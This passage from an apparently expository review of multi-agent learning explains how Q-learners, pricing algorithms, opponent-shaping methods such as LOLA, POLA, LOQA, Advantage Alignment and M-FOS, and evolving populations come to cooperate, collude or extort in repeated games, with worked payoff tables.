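| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 86% |
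| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 97% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 99% |

More exploration undermines cooperation because the learners find out more often what each move earns when only one of them makes it. Mutual defection is also a resting point at every value of g, and the starting estimates determine whether the learners settle there or on cooperation.

The proof assumes that both learners start with the same estimates. Without that assumption the system can behave chaotically, though Banchio and Mantegazza found that it still hovers around a similar point. Their learners coordinate without sharing a table of estimates, whereas those in the theorem of Bertrand and colleagues share one.

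The fluid approximation averages out randomness, but randomness can affect whether learners cooperate. Dolgopolov (2024) and Xu and Zhao (2024) analysed the prisoner's dilemma without memory using stochastic stability, which identifies where a randomly disturbed process spends nearly all its time as the disturbances become rare. Meylahn and Schäfer cite both papers among work showing that random fluctuations can be central to sustaining or breaking up cooperation.

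Coupling also occurs outside the prisoner's dilemma. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers whose Q-learners chose which of three search keywords to bid on: their own brand, the rival's brand and a neutral term. Bidding on all three was always the best choice in a single round. In 18 of 50 runs, however, the advertisers learned to leave each other's brand alone, which raised their expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 a round. They too occasionally competed for a while before returning to this arrangement.

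### Learning from the moves not taken

The coupling depends on learners revising the estimate for one move at a time. A learner could instead see its partner's move, work out what the other choice would have earned, and revise both estimates every round. In the investment game, defecting always earns 2 − g more than cooperating, so the gap between the two estimates moves steadily towards 2 − g whatever the partner does, and the learner ends up defecting. Banchio and Mantegazza proved more generally that a learner that revises all its estimates at the same rate learns the dominant move, the one that is best against anything the others do. With g = 1.8, two learners that revise both estimates earn about 2 each per round, while two that revise one at a time can earn close to 3.6 each.

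*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) had found the same contrast in a simulated market. Two firms sold identical goods that cost 2 each to make, and the firm with the lower price got all the customers. The monopoly price was 10, and the competitive price was 2.03 or 2.13. The algorithms had no memory of past prices and gave no weight to future profit, so neither could gain by building a reputation for punishment. They began by estimating that each price would earn more than any profit they could actually make, and they always charged the price with the highest estimate.

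When the algorithms updated only the price they had charged, all 100 runs ended well above the competitive level. The median final price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06. When they updated every price, all 100 runs ended at 2.13, after about 105 rounds.

In one of the high-price runs, both firms settled on 8.89, and each earned about 3.45 a round, half of the total profit. A firm that cut its price to 8.79, the next price down, would have captured the whole market and earned 6.79. But each firm's estimate for 8.79 had fallen below 3.45 in earlier rounds, when the firm charged that price and earned less than estimated, typically because its rival charged less. The firm could correct the estimate only by trying 8.79 again.

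Most of the effect disappeared when Asker and colleagues gave the algorithms one piece of information, that a higher price never increases sales. The algorithms could then lower some implausibly high estimates without trying the prices. The median final price was 2.13 and the highest was 3.84. Random experimentation reduced the effect less. In Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, the median was still 4.15 after 10,000 rounds with the heaviest experimentation tested. Adding competitors reduced the effect more, and with five firms only 12% of runs ended above the competitive level.

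Two learners can also fail to discover the gain from undercutting because their experiments are coordinated. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied pricing with a bandit algorithm, a learner that chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the one it picks. Their algorithm, Upper Confidence Bound, adds a bonus to its payoff estimate for any option it has seldom tried, then picks the option with the highest total. As Banchio and Mantegazza describe the result, coordinated experiments kept prices above the competitive level. In the extreme case, two identical copies without any randomness always charge the same price, so neither observes what happens when it alone is cheaper. In the investment game with g = 1.8, such copies would only ever receive 3.6 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so they would cooperate.

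### High prices when both sellers optimise

Each of these learners is making a mistake, because it could earn more in the current round by defecting or undercutting. Economists often don't count such cases as collusion. Calvano and colleagues, for instance, distinguish high prices that firms maintain through reward and punishment from high prices that result from a failure to optimise.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that high prices can arise without threats even if both sellers optimise successfully. In their basic model, two sellers with no costs choose among k evenly spaced prices from 1/k to 1. The seller with the lower price gets the sale, and the sellers split it if their prices are equal. The monopoly price is 1, and the competitive price is at most 2/k, which is close to zero if k is large.

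The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which over a long run earns nearly as much per round as the best single price would have earned against the prices the rival charged. The second seller draws its price from the same probability distribution in every round. It ignores the first seller's prices, so it can't threaten to respond to them.

Suppose the second seller picks every price with equal probability. If the first seller charges p, it is cheaper with probability of about 1 − p, so it earns about p(1 − p) per round. These earnings are highest at p = 1/2, and the no-regret algorithm settles near that price. With finely spaced prices, the first seller earns about 1/4 per round, the second earns about 1/8, and the buyer pays an average of 3/8.

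The theorem covers any no-regret algorithm and any rival that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random in this way. Both sellers then earn at least a fixed fraction of the monopoly revenue, however finely spaced the prices are. The fraction in the proof is small, but when Arunachaleswaran and colleagues numerically calculated the second seller's best distribution for up to 200 prices, each seller earned about 0.37 a round and the buyer paid about 0.74. With 100 prices, every price from 0.36 to 0.98 is about equally profitable for the first seller, and a tiny extra chance that the second seller charges 0.99 is enough to make the first choose 0.98.

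These strategies can also form an equilibrium if the first seller uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. This stronger guarantee means that the seller could not have earned appreciably more by replacing every use of one price with another, for instance by charging 0.4 whenever it charged 0.5. If the second seller uses its best fixed distribution, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm, including one that makes threats.

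The result depends on the sellers using different kinds of algorithm. If both use no-swap-regret algorithms, prices fall to the competitive level. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that the same happens when two sellers both use mean-based no-regret algorithms, which favour whichever price would have done best against the rival's average past behaviour. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (October 2025), the computer scientist Jason Hartline objects that these high prices aren't collusion, because collusion is "a two-way thing". He would allow only no-swap-regret pricing algorithms. The outcome isn't mutual reciprocity, since the second seller charges the same mix of prices no matter what the first one does.

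High joint payoffs are therefore not evidence on their own that learners have discovered reciprocity, even if neither player could do better by changing its algorithm. This is also true of learners that could retaliate. In their longer paper, Asker and colleagues compared versions of the algorithm that updates only the price it charged. The median price was 8.34 without memory and 8.75 when the algorithms remembered the last round's prices but gave no weight to future profit. It reached the monopoly price of 10 when they had the same memory and a discount factor of 0.95. The prospect of punishment could deter a price cut only in that last version, but prices were already most of the way to the monopoly level in the other two.

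## Learners that take account of how the other player learns

Two independent policy-gradient learners usually end up defecting, although each can adjust its strategy smoothly in any direction. The donation game, a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma, shows why. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, where b > c. Defecting changes neither player's payoff. The payoffs are therefore T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

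### Why independent gradient learners defect

Suppose each player cooperates with probability p if the other has just cooperated and with probability q if the other has just defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly a player responds to the other's last move. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who ignores what the other does.

One extra act of cooperation costs c now. It makes the other player likelier to cooperate in the next round by r, which is worth δ·r·b. Cooperating therefore pays only if

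δ·r·b > c.

The extra cooperation can prompt further responses in later rounds, but these only scale the net gain or loss without changing its sign. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, r must exceed 0.37 for there to be a net gain. If a player starts with random values of p and q, its r is 0 on average and exceeds 0.37 about one time in five. Both players start above this threshold only about one time in 25.

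The condition is the same whether the other player has just cooperated or just defected, because the other player's next move depends only on the learner's current move. An independent gradient learner therefore raises both p and q or lowers both, whereas becoming more reciprocal would require raising p and lowering q.

Learning reciprocity is thus circular, because neither player gains from being responsive until the other has learned to respond. Player 1 could teach Player 2 to cooperate by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. But if Player 1 is an independent learner, it treats Player 2's strategy as fixed, so its gradient omits the benefit of teaching.

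The starting strategy can still affect the outcome. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) followed the payoff gradient from 6,561 evenly spaced memory-one strategies, always measuring a strategy's payoff against a copy of itself. The benefit was ten times the cost and the players didn't discount the future, so the threshold for r was only 0.1. Even then, just 28% of the starting points led to full cooperation, while 21% led to full defection and the rest ended in between.

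### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster and colleagues put the missing benefit into the learning rule. They called their method Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Write θ¹ and θ² for the parameters of the two players' strategies, and V¹ and V² for their expected total payoffs. A naive learner climbs V¹(θ¹, θ²), its payoff against Player 2's current strategy. A LOLA learner climbs

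V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²).

This is Player 1's payoff after Player 2 has taken one naive learning step of size η. The symbol ∇₂ stands for the slope with respect to Player 2's parameters. The step depends on θ¹, because Player 1's strategy affects which changes raise Player 2's payoff. For small steps, the update with step size α becomes

θ¹ ← θ¹ + α [ ∇₁V¹ + η (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V² ].

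The first term in the bracket is the naive update. The second term multiplies two quantities for each of Player 2's parameters: how much Player 1 would gain if that parameter rose, and how a change in Player 1's strategy would affect Player 2's incentive to raise it. The product is large when Player 1 can make it profitable for Player 2 to learn something that benefits Player 1.

In a donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, both players initially cooperate with probability 1/2 in every round. If payoffs are discounted averages per round and the parameters are the cooperation probabilities themselves, the two rules change Player 1's strategy in the following directions.

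| Player 1's probability of cooperating | Naive update | LOLA update |
|---|---|---|
| After Player 2 cooperated (p) | −0.45 | −0.45 + 3.28η |
| After Player 2 defected (q) | −0.45 | −0.45 − 3.28η |

The naive learner cooperates less in both situations. The LOLA learner lowers q, and if η is above about 0.14, it also raises p. It becomes more responsive even though Player 2 does not respond at all yet, because its responsiveness changes what Player 2 will learn next.

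Foerster and colleagues tested the rule with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection, 0 for defecting on a cooperator and −3 for cooperating with a defector. This is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 2 subtracted from every payoff. The discount factor was 0.96, so r had to exceed 0.52. Each player had a memory-one strategy of five probabilities.

In 50 runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners learned to defect in every situation and averaged −1.98 a round. Because the gradients were exact, noisy estimates can't explain this failure. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat, with a probability of 81% by the researchers' measure. When both kinds of learner estimated the gradients from sampled games, the naive pairs still averaged −1.98, while the LOLA pairs averaged −1.17 and their probability of playing tit-for-tat fell to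 66%.

A separate comparison showed that a player does better by using LOLA, whichever of the two rules its partner uses.

| Player's learning rule | Payoff against a naive learner | Payoff against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes LOLA in a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers. LOLA's developers had seen independently trained learners defect continually, and were surprised when the LOLA learners rediscovered tit-for-tat.

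### What LOLA has to know and assume

A LOLA learner needs the other player's parameters and payoffs to compute its update. Foerster and colleagues removed the need to see the parameters by having each learner fit a model of the other player's strategy to that player's observed moves. They tried this in the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA learners took were their own colour when they could see each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer them.

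LOLA also assumes that the other player is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. This does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) showed that it can lead to heavy losses in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Going straight against a driver who swerves earns 1, and if both go straight each loses 100. A LOLA learner goes straight to teach its partner to swerve. Two LOLA learners both did this and averaged about −86 per round.

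A less obvious weakness of LOLA is that its result depends on how the learner's strategy is represented. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, applied LOLA to two pairs of neural networks that behaved identically but had different weights. After a single update, the two pairs played very different strategies. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA learners with neural networks often ended up defecting unconditionally.

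Zhao and colleagues also produced the failure without neural networks. They kept the five-number strategies but changed the coordinates, so that raising one of the numbers also lowered the probability of cooperating in the other four situations. The learners could still express all the same strategies, including tit-for-tat, but they no longer learned tit-for-tat. A gradient step limits how far the parameters move, and in different coordinates the same distance corresponds to a different change in behaviour. LOLA's success with tit-for-tat was therefore partly due to writing memory-one strategies so that each number controls one situation.

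Zhao and colleagues' remedy, proximal LOLA (POLA), penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters. Each learner looks for the strategy that maximises its payoff after its partner's next update, minus a penalty for changing its own probabilities of cooperating. It assumes that its partner updates in the same way. In the ideal version, two strategies that behave alike still do so after an update, even if their parameters differ. Finding the exact optimum is usually too hard, so POLA approximates it with repeated gradient steps. It learned reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA, including with neural networks and with partners whose strategies it had to infer.

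### Shaping the partner through its payoffs

POLA is slow because each update simulates several of the partner's learning steps and calculates how each would change with the learner's own strategy. LOLA also requires a lot of computation, for a related reason. According to Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules LOLA out for language models.

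The learner in *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues, 2024) assumes that its partner favours the moves the partner values most, much as a Q-learner does, and it does not simulate the partner's learning. Suppose both players start out moving at random. If the learner begins to defect more often after its partner defects, defecting becomes less valuable to the partner, who will then defect less. Cooperating more often after the partner cooperates likewise makes cooperating more valuable to the partner. The learner can work out these effects from the games it has already played.

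In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOQA reached a strategy close to tit-for-tat after about 15 minutes of training on one graphics processor. In a Coin Game on a three-by-three grid, it took 2 hours, while POLA took 8. The difference grew on larger grids, where a player needs several moves to retaliate for a stolen coin and is less likely to discover retaliation by chance. On grids up to six by six, all the LOQA runs met a strict standard for cooperating with one another and resisting a permanent defector. No POLA run met that standard on grids larger than three by three.

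Training for too long could make the learners worse at reciprocity. Aghajohari and colleagues observed that once two learners cooperated in every round, they had no defections to respond to, so they became less likely to retaliate. In the Coin Game, the researchers added earlier versions of the learner as partners, which made it more cooperative with itself and harder for players that always defect to exploit.

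### The Advantage Alignment update

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the method to a short formula. The advantage of a move is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average prospects in the same situation. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes moves with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces Player 1's advantage in round t with

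A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + β·δ·( Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ δᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ )·A²ₜ.

A¹ and A² are the two players' advantages, and the sum runs over the earlier rounds k, with recent rounds counting most. The weight β reflects how strongly the other player is assumed to favour moves with higher values. The added term multiplies Player 1's recent advantages by Player 2's advantage in the present round. Player 1 therefore becomes more likely to make moves that help Player 2 when it has been doing well, and moves that hurt Player 2 when it has been doing badly.

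Suppose β = 1 and δ = 0.9, and only the previous round matters. In that round, Player 1 got an advantage of 2 if Player 2 cooperated and −2 if Player 2 defected. In the present round, Player 2 gets an advantage of 2 if Player 1 cooperates and −2 if Player 1 defects. Player 1's own advantage in the present round is −0.5 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting. The added term is then 3.24 or −3.24, which gives the totals below.

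| Player 2's last move | Total for cooperating now | Total for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | −0.5 + 3.24 = 2.74 | 0.5 − 3.24 = −2.74 |
| Defected | −0.5 − 3.24 = −3.74 | 0.5 + 3.24 = 3.74 |

Ordinary learning would favour defecting in both rows. With the added term, Player 1 becomes more likely to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect on a defector. Duque and colleagues found that their learners settled on something close to tit-for-tat, even when the learners were recurrent neural networks that could use the whole history of the game. They also proved that, under certain technical conditions, the extra terms in LOLA and LOQA have essentially the same form, a product of the two players' advantages.

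Another of their theorems shows that the added term is zero when two players are at an equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium, so learners that have fully settled into it will stay there. The method affects which equilibrium learners approach when they start elsewhere.

The formula also works in games for which nobody has specified a tit-for-tat strategy. Duque and colleagues tried it in Commons Harvest, in which seven players gather apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. The players see only part of the orchard, as raw pixels. Five copies of the trained learner played alongside two players that overharvested. On a scale from 0 for random play to 1 for a baseline trained to exploit others, the copies averaged 1.63, and no other method scored above 0.94. The 1.63 came from the best of ten trained versions, so a typical run may score lower. Piche and colleagues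 have since applied the same update to language models.

### Extortion

A player who shapes its partner's learning doesn't have to share the gains equally. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can use an extortion strategy, which makes cooperating the other player's best reply but gives the extortioner the larger share of the gains.

In the donation game, a player can extort the other with a stingy form of tit-for-tat. The extorter never cooperates after the other player defects, and cooperates with probability r < 1 after the other player cooperates. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, the other player does best to cooperate in every round as long as r is above 0.37. The long-run averages are then as follows.

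| Extorter's chance of returning cooperation | Extorter's average | Other player's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

The other player would get 0 by defecting forever, so it accepts even the last arrangement. The condition δ·r·b > c thus determines how little an extorter can give back. A naive learner is especially easy to extort because it treats the extorter's strategy as fixed and takes whatever improves its own payoff. A player that recognised the extorter as a learner might refuse to cooperate until it received better terms.

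Lu and colleagues built a learner that found extortion without a model of how its partner learns. Model-free opponent shaping, or M-FOS, treats the partner's course of learning as one long game. In each step, M-FOS chooses a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two players collect their payoffs, and the partner updates its own strategy. M-FOS then sees both strategies and chooses again. It maximises its total payoff over 100 such steps, so it can accept a low payoff early if that leads the partner to learn a strategy that gives M-FOS higher payoffs later.

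The experiments used the same payoffs as the LOLA experiments. Against naive learners, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the naive learners averaged −2.14. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until its partner cooperated, then switched between a policy resembling extortion and outright defection. Extortion alone can't explain the −2.14, because a player can always secure at least −2 by defecting. M-FOS also exploited the naive learner's small learning steps by defecting while its partner was still learning to stop cooperating.

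Lu and colleagues removed this delay by training M-FOS against a partner that saw its next strategy and calculated the best reply to it. M-FOS now scored −0.71, still better than the −1 for mutual cooperation, and its strategy closely matched the kind that Press and Dyson had described. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers had not expected this either, and argue that if M-FOS had come a decade earlier, finding this strategy would have counted as a machine's discovery instead of a rediscovery.

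M-FOS also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, when it was trained with a genetic algorithm, which tries many candidate learners and keeps the best. A version trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, only drew with LOLA, at about −1 each.

When two M-FOS learners meet, each learns how to influence the other while treating the other's way of influencing it as fixed, so the problem with independent learners recurs in the larger game. Lu and colleagues note that such learning is unstable and depends heavily on where it starts. They therefore paired each M-FOS learner with naive learners at first and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS learners, a simple form of training against varied partners. Each M-FOS learner thus learned to exploit partners that didn't retaliate before it met ones that did. The result was mostly tit-for-tat, with an average payoff of −1.01.

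### How much the designers supplied

The designers of these learners may have partly built reciprocity in, but LOLA's behaviour in other games is evidence that its rule is not just a disguised version of tit-for-tat. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so neither can gain from cooperating. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA learners reached it almost every time, while naive learners kept switching between predictable strategies. In Chicken, the same rule produced reckless driving.

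LOLA's designers built in the fact that the other player is learning, along with that player's learning rule and payoffs. This information removes the obstacle that defeats independent learners. The learner's reward is still only its own payoff, so LOLA meets the basic condition for discovering reciprocity without being told. But its success doesn't show that a learner could work out from its payoffs alone that its partner adapts.

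Advantage Alignment is more vulnerable to the objection. Its formula makes a learner help a partner when things have gone well and harm the partner when they have gone badly, which is close to a definition of reciprocity. But Duque and colleagues derived the formula from the assumptions that each player maximises its own payoff and favours moves with higher values, neither of which involves reciprocity. The derivation is good evidence that reciprocity is a sound way for a self-interested player to influence another. However, a learner that starts with the formula has received most of that conclusion from its designers.

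*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) compares shaping methods by the information each requires, such as the other player's actions, policy, payoffs and learning rule. By this standard, M-FOS comes closest to discovery. It uses general-purpose optimisers to maximise its own payoff, without access to its partner's payoffs or learning rule. In the prisoner's dilemma it observed its partner's strategy directly. In the Coin Game it had to rely on past play, but still led its partner to take fewer of the wrong coins.

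The main contribution of Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) is to score a learner over a period long enough for its partner to change. An independent learner adjusts its strategy after each batch of games, and its score never includes the effect on what its partner learns later. M-FOS's score does include that effect, and M-FOS discovers both tit-for-tat and extortion, depending on whether its partner can influence its learning in return.

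## Reciprocity from varied partners

A learner that always meets the same partner needs only a best reply to that partner. That reply may be unconditional, as it is against both tit-for-tat and a permanent defector. If half the partners play tit-for-tat and half always defect, and the learner can't tell in advance which it has met, it does better by responding to its partner's moves. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, four possible plans earn these discounted totals.

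| Learner's plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against a permanent defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 19.5 |
| Defect once, then cooperate only if the partner's first move was cooperation | 29.3 | 10 | 19.65 |

Both conditional plans clearly beat the unconditional ones. The last plan narrowly beats tit-for-tat because it loses nothing to the defector while identifying its partner.

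Two learners that train only against each other may never encounter varied behaviour, so the variety has to come from another source. Baker (2020) points out in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* that such learners tend to become permanent defectors before they encounter it, and then neither sees any behaviour worth responding to.

### Evolutionary search

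Evolutionary search scores strategies over whole games, keeps the better ones and fills the next generation with altered copies. Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, applied it to strategies that remember three rounds. Three rounds have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, so a string of 64 Cs and Ds gives the move after each one. Six more letters describe three imaginary rounds before the game, which determine how the strategy opens. There are 2⁷⁰, or about 10²¹, possible 70-letter strings.

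Each run began with 20 strategies encoded as random strings. Every strategy played games of 151 rounds against eight programs from Axelrod's second tournament, and its score was a weighted average of its payoffs. Axelrod chose these eight because results against them accounted for 98% of the variation in the full tournament's scores. Higher-scoring strategies had more offspring, and each offspring combined its two parents' strings, with an occasional random change.

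After 50 generations, the median strategy in most runs did about as well as tit-for-tat, and the evolved strategies made the same move as tit-for-tat 95% of the time. They kept cooperating after mutual cooperation, retaliated against an unprovoked defection, and went back to cooperating when their partner did.

In 11 of the 40 runs, the median strategy scored at least 450 points, substantially more than tit-for-tat's 428. These strategies defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, which tested whether their partner could be exploited. They exploited one of the eight programs and established mutual cooperation with most of the others, much like the last plan in the table. Axelrod doubted that they would do well elsewhere, since they depended on the exploitable program remaining as common as it was in these runs.

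The eight opponents were programs written by people, and most rewarded reciprocity. In a second experiment, Axelrod removed them and had the 20 evolving strategies play only one another. Cooperation fell at first, because few of the random strategies responded to their partner's moves and defection was the best reply to the rest. After 10 or 20 generations, some strategies began to reciprocate. They did well with one another and lost little to defectors, so they spread, and cooperation recovered. This is stronger evidence of discovery, because all the partners had evolved in the same search.

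Reciprocators can spread from small numbers. Suppose a share x of a large population plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. With the totals in the table, a tit-for-tat player averages 30x + 9(1 − x) and a defector averages 14x + 10(1 − x). Tit-for-tat does better once x exceeds 1/17, or about 6%.

Tit-for-tat may then give way to a more forgiving strategy. In 1992 Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations of reactive strategies, which depend only on the other player's last move, and let more successful strategies become more common. According to Wolfe and Plotkin's *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), these populations usually ended in unconditional defection. Occasionally tit-for-tat became established, which allowed generous tit-for-tat to spread. This strategy always returns cooperation but forgives some defections. Generous players recover from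 accidental defections, which gives them an advantage over tit-for-tat once defectors are rare. In Discover Magazine's account of the work, Sigmund warned against treating generous cooperation as the usual outcome. When Imhof and Nowak later added mutation, the populations cycled between cooperation and defection indefinitely.

### What the search is scored on

Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against a much larger field of opponents, drawn from a library of more than 170. Despite the title, they used evolutionary search and a related method, particle swarm optimisation, and scored each candidate on its average payoff. The strategies included lookup tables, small neural networks and finite state machines. A finite state machine chooses its move according to an internal state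 that changes with the partner's moves.

They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times, with 200 rounds per match. Trained strategies took the top 11 places by median score, and tit-for-tat never came first in any run. The best strategy was a lookup table that used the partner's first two moves and both players' last two moves. It averaged 2.96 points a round, close to the 3 points each player gets for mutual cooperation.

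The leading strategies never defected first, but they soon retaliated against opponents that did. They won relatively few matches. A permanent defector outscored its opponent in about 160 of its 175 matches but didn't come near the top, because winning a match with a low score adds little to the total. When Harper and colleagues limited the search to fixed rules with one round of memory, it produced grim trigger. With the same payoffs, that is the only cooperative rule that two Q-learners with one round of memory could settle on.

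The trained strategies had an advantage in this tournament because they had trained against many of their opponents. They lost their lead when the researchers flipped 5% of all moves at random. A human-designed program built to cope with such errors then won about three quarters of the tournaments, ahead of two strategies trained with noise.

A different score can produce a different kind of conditional cooperation. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) scored strategies on how often they took over a small population. Half the players started with the candidate strategy and half with an opponent's. At each step, one player was selected with probability proportional to its payoff, and a copy of it replaced a player chosen at random.

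Two of the three strategies trained in this way developed a handshake. One opened with two cooperative moves and a defection, and went on cooperating only if its partner had done the same. This protects a population from takeover, because copies cooperate with one another and defect on almost every other strategy. But it fits poorly with reciprocity, because the strategy also defects on partners that cooperate from the start. The third strategy, trained with 1% noise, had no handshake. It cooperated with any cooperative partner, but after a few defections it defected for the rest of the match. Strategies that Knight and colleagues took from the earlier training for average payoff were among the best at spreading through a population from a single player, but they resisted takeover less well than the strategies with handshakes.

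### Fast and slow learners in one population

Two independent gradient learners usually end up defecting because neither gains from being responsive until the other is. A population can avoid this outcome if its members learn at different speeds. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 gradient learners in a donation game with b = 1 and c = 1/2. As before, each learner had probabilities p of returning cooperation and q of forgiving a defection. Both started at random values and stayed between 0.001 and 0.999. At each step, every learner played everyone else and moved p and q in the direction that most increased its own average payoff.

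Without discounting, cooperating pays if the partner's responsiveness, r = p − q, exceeds c/b, which is 1/2. Only one in eight random strategies is that responsive, so every learner gains at the start by cooperating less.

When all the learners had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in permanent defection, with payoffs close to zero. When their rates varied evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, with payoffs close to the maximum of 1/2 per round. The slow learners caused this shift to cooperation, which happened in four stages.

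1. **Fast learners become defectors.** They quickly lower both p and q, while the slow learners have barely moved.
2. **Slow learners stop forgiving.** Their partners now defect almost all the time, so the slow learners hardly ever use p, and changing it has little effect on their payoffs. Against a population of pure defectors, the gradient lowers q 999 times as fast as p. A slow learner that started with a high p keeps it and ends up close to tit-for-tat.
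3. **Reciprocity begins to pay.** Hardly anyone now forgives a defection, but enough learners still return cooperation for greater responsiveness to raise payoffs. Eventually even the defectors gain by becoming more reciprocal.
4. **Forgiveness returns.** The learners move towards tit-for-tat and then raise q until their responsiveness falls to 1/2. At that point a partner gains nothing by cooperating more or less. Each learner returns cooperation almost always and forgives about half of all defections.

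Wolfe and Plotkin changed the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed and confirmed that the early stages determine the outcome. Populations that had started with varied rates still reached generous tit-for-tat after switching to equal rates, provided these were low enough, while those that had started with equal rates still ended in defection after switching to varied ones. After random disturbances, populations playing generous tit-for-tat returned to full reciprocity in all 500 simulations if their rates varied, but never did if their rates were equal.

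The result depends on the payoffs and the population size. At some benefit-to-cost ratios, cooperation failed no matter how much the rates varied. With 1,000 learners, the outcome was nearly certain on either side of a sharp boundary, but with ten it often depended on chance.

A population with equal learning rates also approached generous tit-for-tat when small random disturbances affected each learner's updates, although two isolated learners with the same disturbances still defected. Varied rates can preserve reciprocal strategies but can't create them. About 25 of 2,500 random starting strategies will already have both p and q within 0.1 of tit-for-tat, so the learners don't have to invent reciprocity. Still, each one follows only its own payoff, without anticipating how the others will learn.

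### Why extortion can lead to cooperation

The learners in Model-Free Opponent Shaping cooperated after training first against naive learners and then increasingly against one another. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explained why this order works for such learners, which they call learning-aware. The payoffs were T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1.

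As with M-FOS, a learning-aware player learns to extort naive learners, even if it starts by always defecting. When two such players then meet, each one's extortion rewards the other for cooperating, so their play shifts from extortion to mutual cooperation.

Meulemans and colleagues found that cooperation required both kinds of partner. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware players learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware players stayed in mutual defection. Players in those groups don't update during the period that the score covers, so a player never observes its behaviour changing what its partner learns. In a mixed group, a learning-aware player has reason to switch from defection to extortion because of the naive learners, and then from extortion to cooperation because of the other learning-aware players.

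The same account explains why pairs of LOLA learners cooperated when they simulated only a few of their partner's learning steps but not when they simulated many. With many steps, the simulated partner differed too much from the real one, which was also an extorter. The two learners then kept trying to extort each other and earned little.

This route to cooperation still requires a designer to divide the players into fast, naive learners and slow, learning-aware ones.

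### One network in both roles

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed that division. Their players are sequence models, neural networks that take the whole history of a game as input before each move. Such a network can adapt to its partner during a game without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Training changes the weights between games, so the same player can be a fast learner within a game and a slow learner across games.

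Each game lasted 100 rounds and used the same payoffs as Meulemans and colleagues. Each network played half of its training games against another learning network and half against a memory-one player with five random probabilities of cooperating. The network received no label for its partner's type, so it could identify the type only from the moves.

The learner rarely met anything close to tit-for-tat among these random partners, since the chance that all four of a random player's responses fall within 0.1 of tit-for-tat is one in 10,000. But some random players reward cooperation and many don't, so a network that adapts to each of them earns more than one that always plays the same way.

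Weis and colleagues used two training methods: A2C, a standard policy-gradient method for independent learners, and a method they call Predictive Policy Improvement. The second method first trains a network to predict the moves and rewards in a game. Before each move, the network simulates the next 15 rounds for each option and shifts its choice towards the option with the higher predicted payoff. It then retrains on the games it has played. Learners trained by either method came to cooperate with one another.

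To find out why, the researchers separated the process into steps, using Predictive Policy Improvement.

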